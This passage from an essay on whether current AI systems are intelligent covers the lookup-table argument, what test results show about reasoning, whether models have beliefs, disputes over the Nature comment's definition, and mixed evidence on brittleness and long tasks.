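$(10^4)^{20} = 10^{80}$

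which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of these messages are nonsense, but a model with a trillion weights couldn't store replies to more than a tiny fraction of the sensible ones. Maudlin accepts that the table would be impossibly large, and says that language models prove an unintelligent system can be smaller. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what he needed to show.

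Success on a test is strong evidence of a capacity when a system without that capacity would almost certainly have failed. The best tests therefore use new, private problems and check several uses of the same concept. By this standard, the autumn proofs are very good evidence of mathematical reasoning, while a high mark on an old exam is weak evidence. Deciding how new a problem must be takes judgement. People also do better on familiar kinds of question, so a critic who discounts a system's success whenever a problem resembles an old one should discount people's successes in the same way.

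In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) conclude from everyday behaviour, such as answering questions and making suggestions, that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. This behaviour is evidence but not proof, because training on human conversation could produce much of it in a system without desires.

### Words and predictions

Some of the dispute is about what to call the systems we have. The philosopher P.D. Magnus writes in *Turing cycles* (2026) that human-level intelligence is a tangle of abilities, so AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another. The Nature comment's definition also leaves some cases unclear. Daniel Story pointed out on Daily Nous that the definition is based on what people can do, yet the comment dismisses the demand for a body as a bias towards humans. Whether AI meets the definition may depend on whether controlling one's movements counts as a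 mental task.

| Disagreement | Does it imply different behaviour? |
|---|---|
| Does intelligence require goals of one's own? | Mostly not; the comment accepts that models usually act only when a person asks |
| Does a known mechanism make it unnecessary to infer intelligence? | No |
| Are models brittle on unfamiliar problems? | Yes |
| Can they finish long jobs without human correction? | Yes |
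| Can they learn a new occupation as a person does? | Yes |

The evidence on the last three questions is mixed. Leading models handle altered arithmetic problems well but new grid puzzles less well. They can finish many long programming tasks but have done badly at open-ended research.

Chen, Belkin and colleagues compare models with ordinary individuals, so when models fall short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees, they could fairly reply that most people would too. But many people who couldn't do the work today could learn it within a year, and METR's tasks are too short to show whether a model could learn it too.
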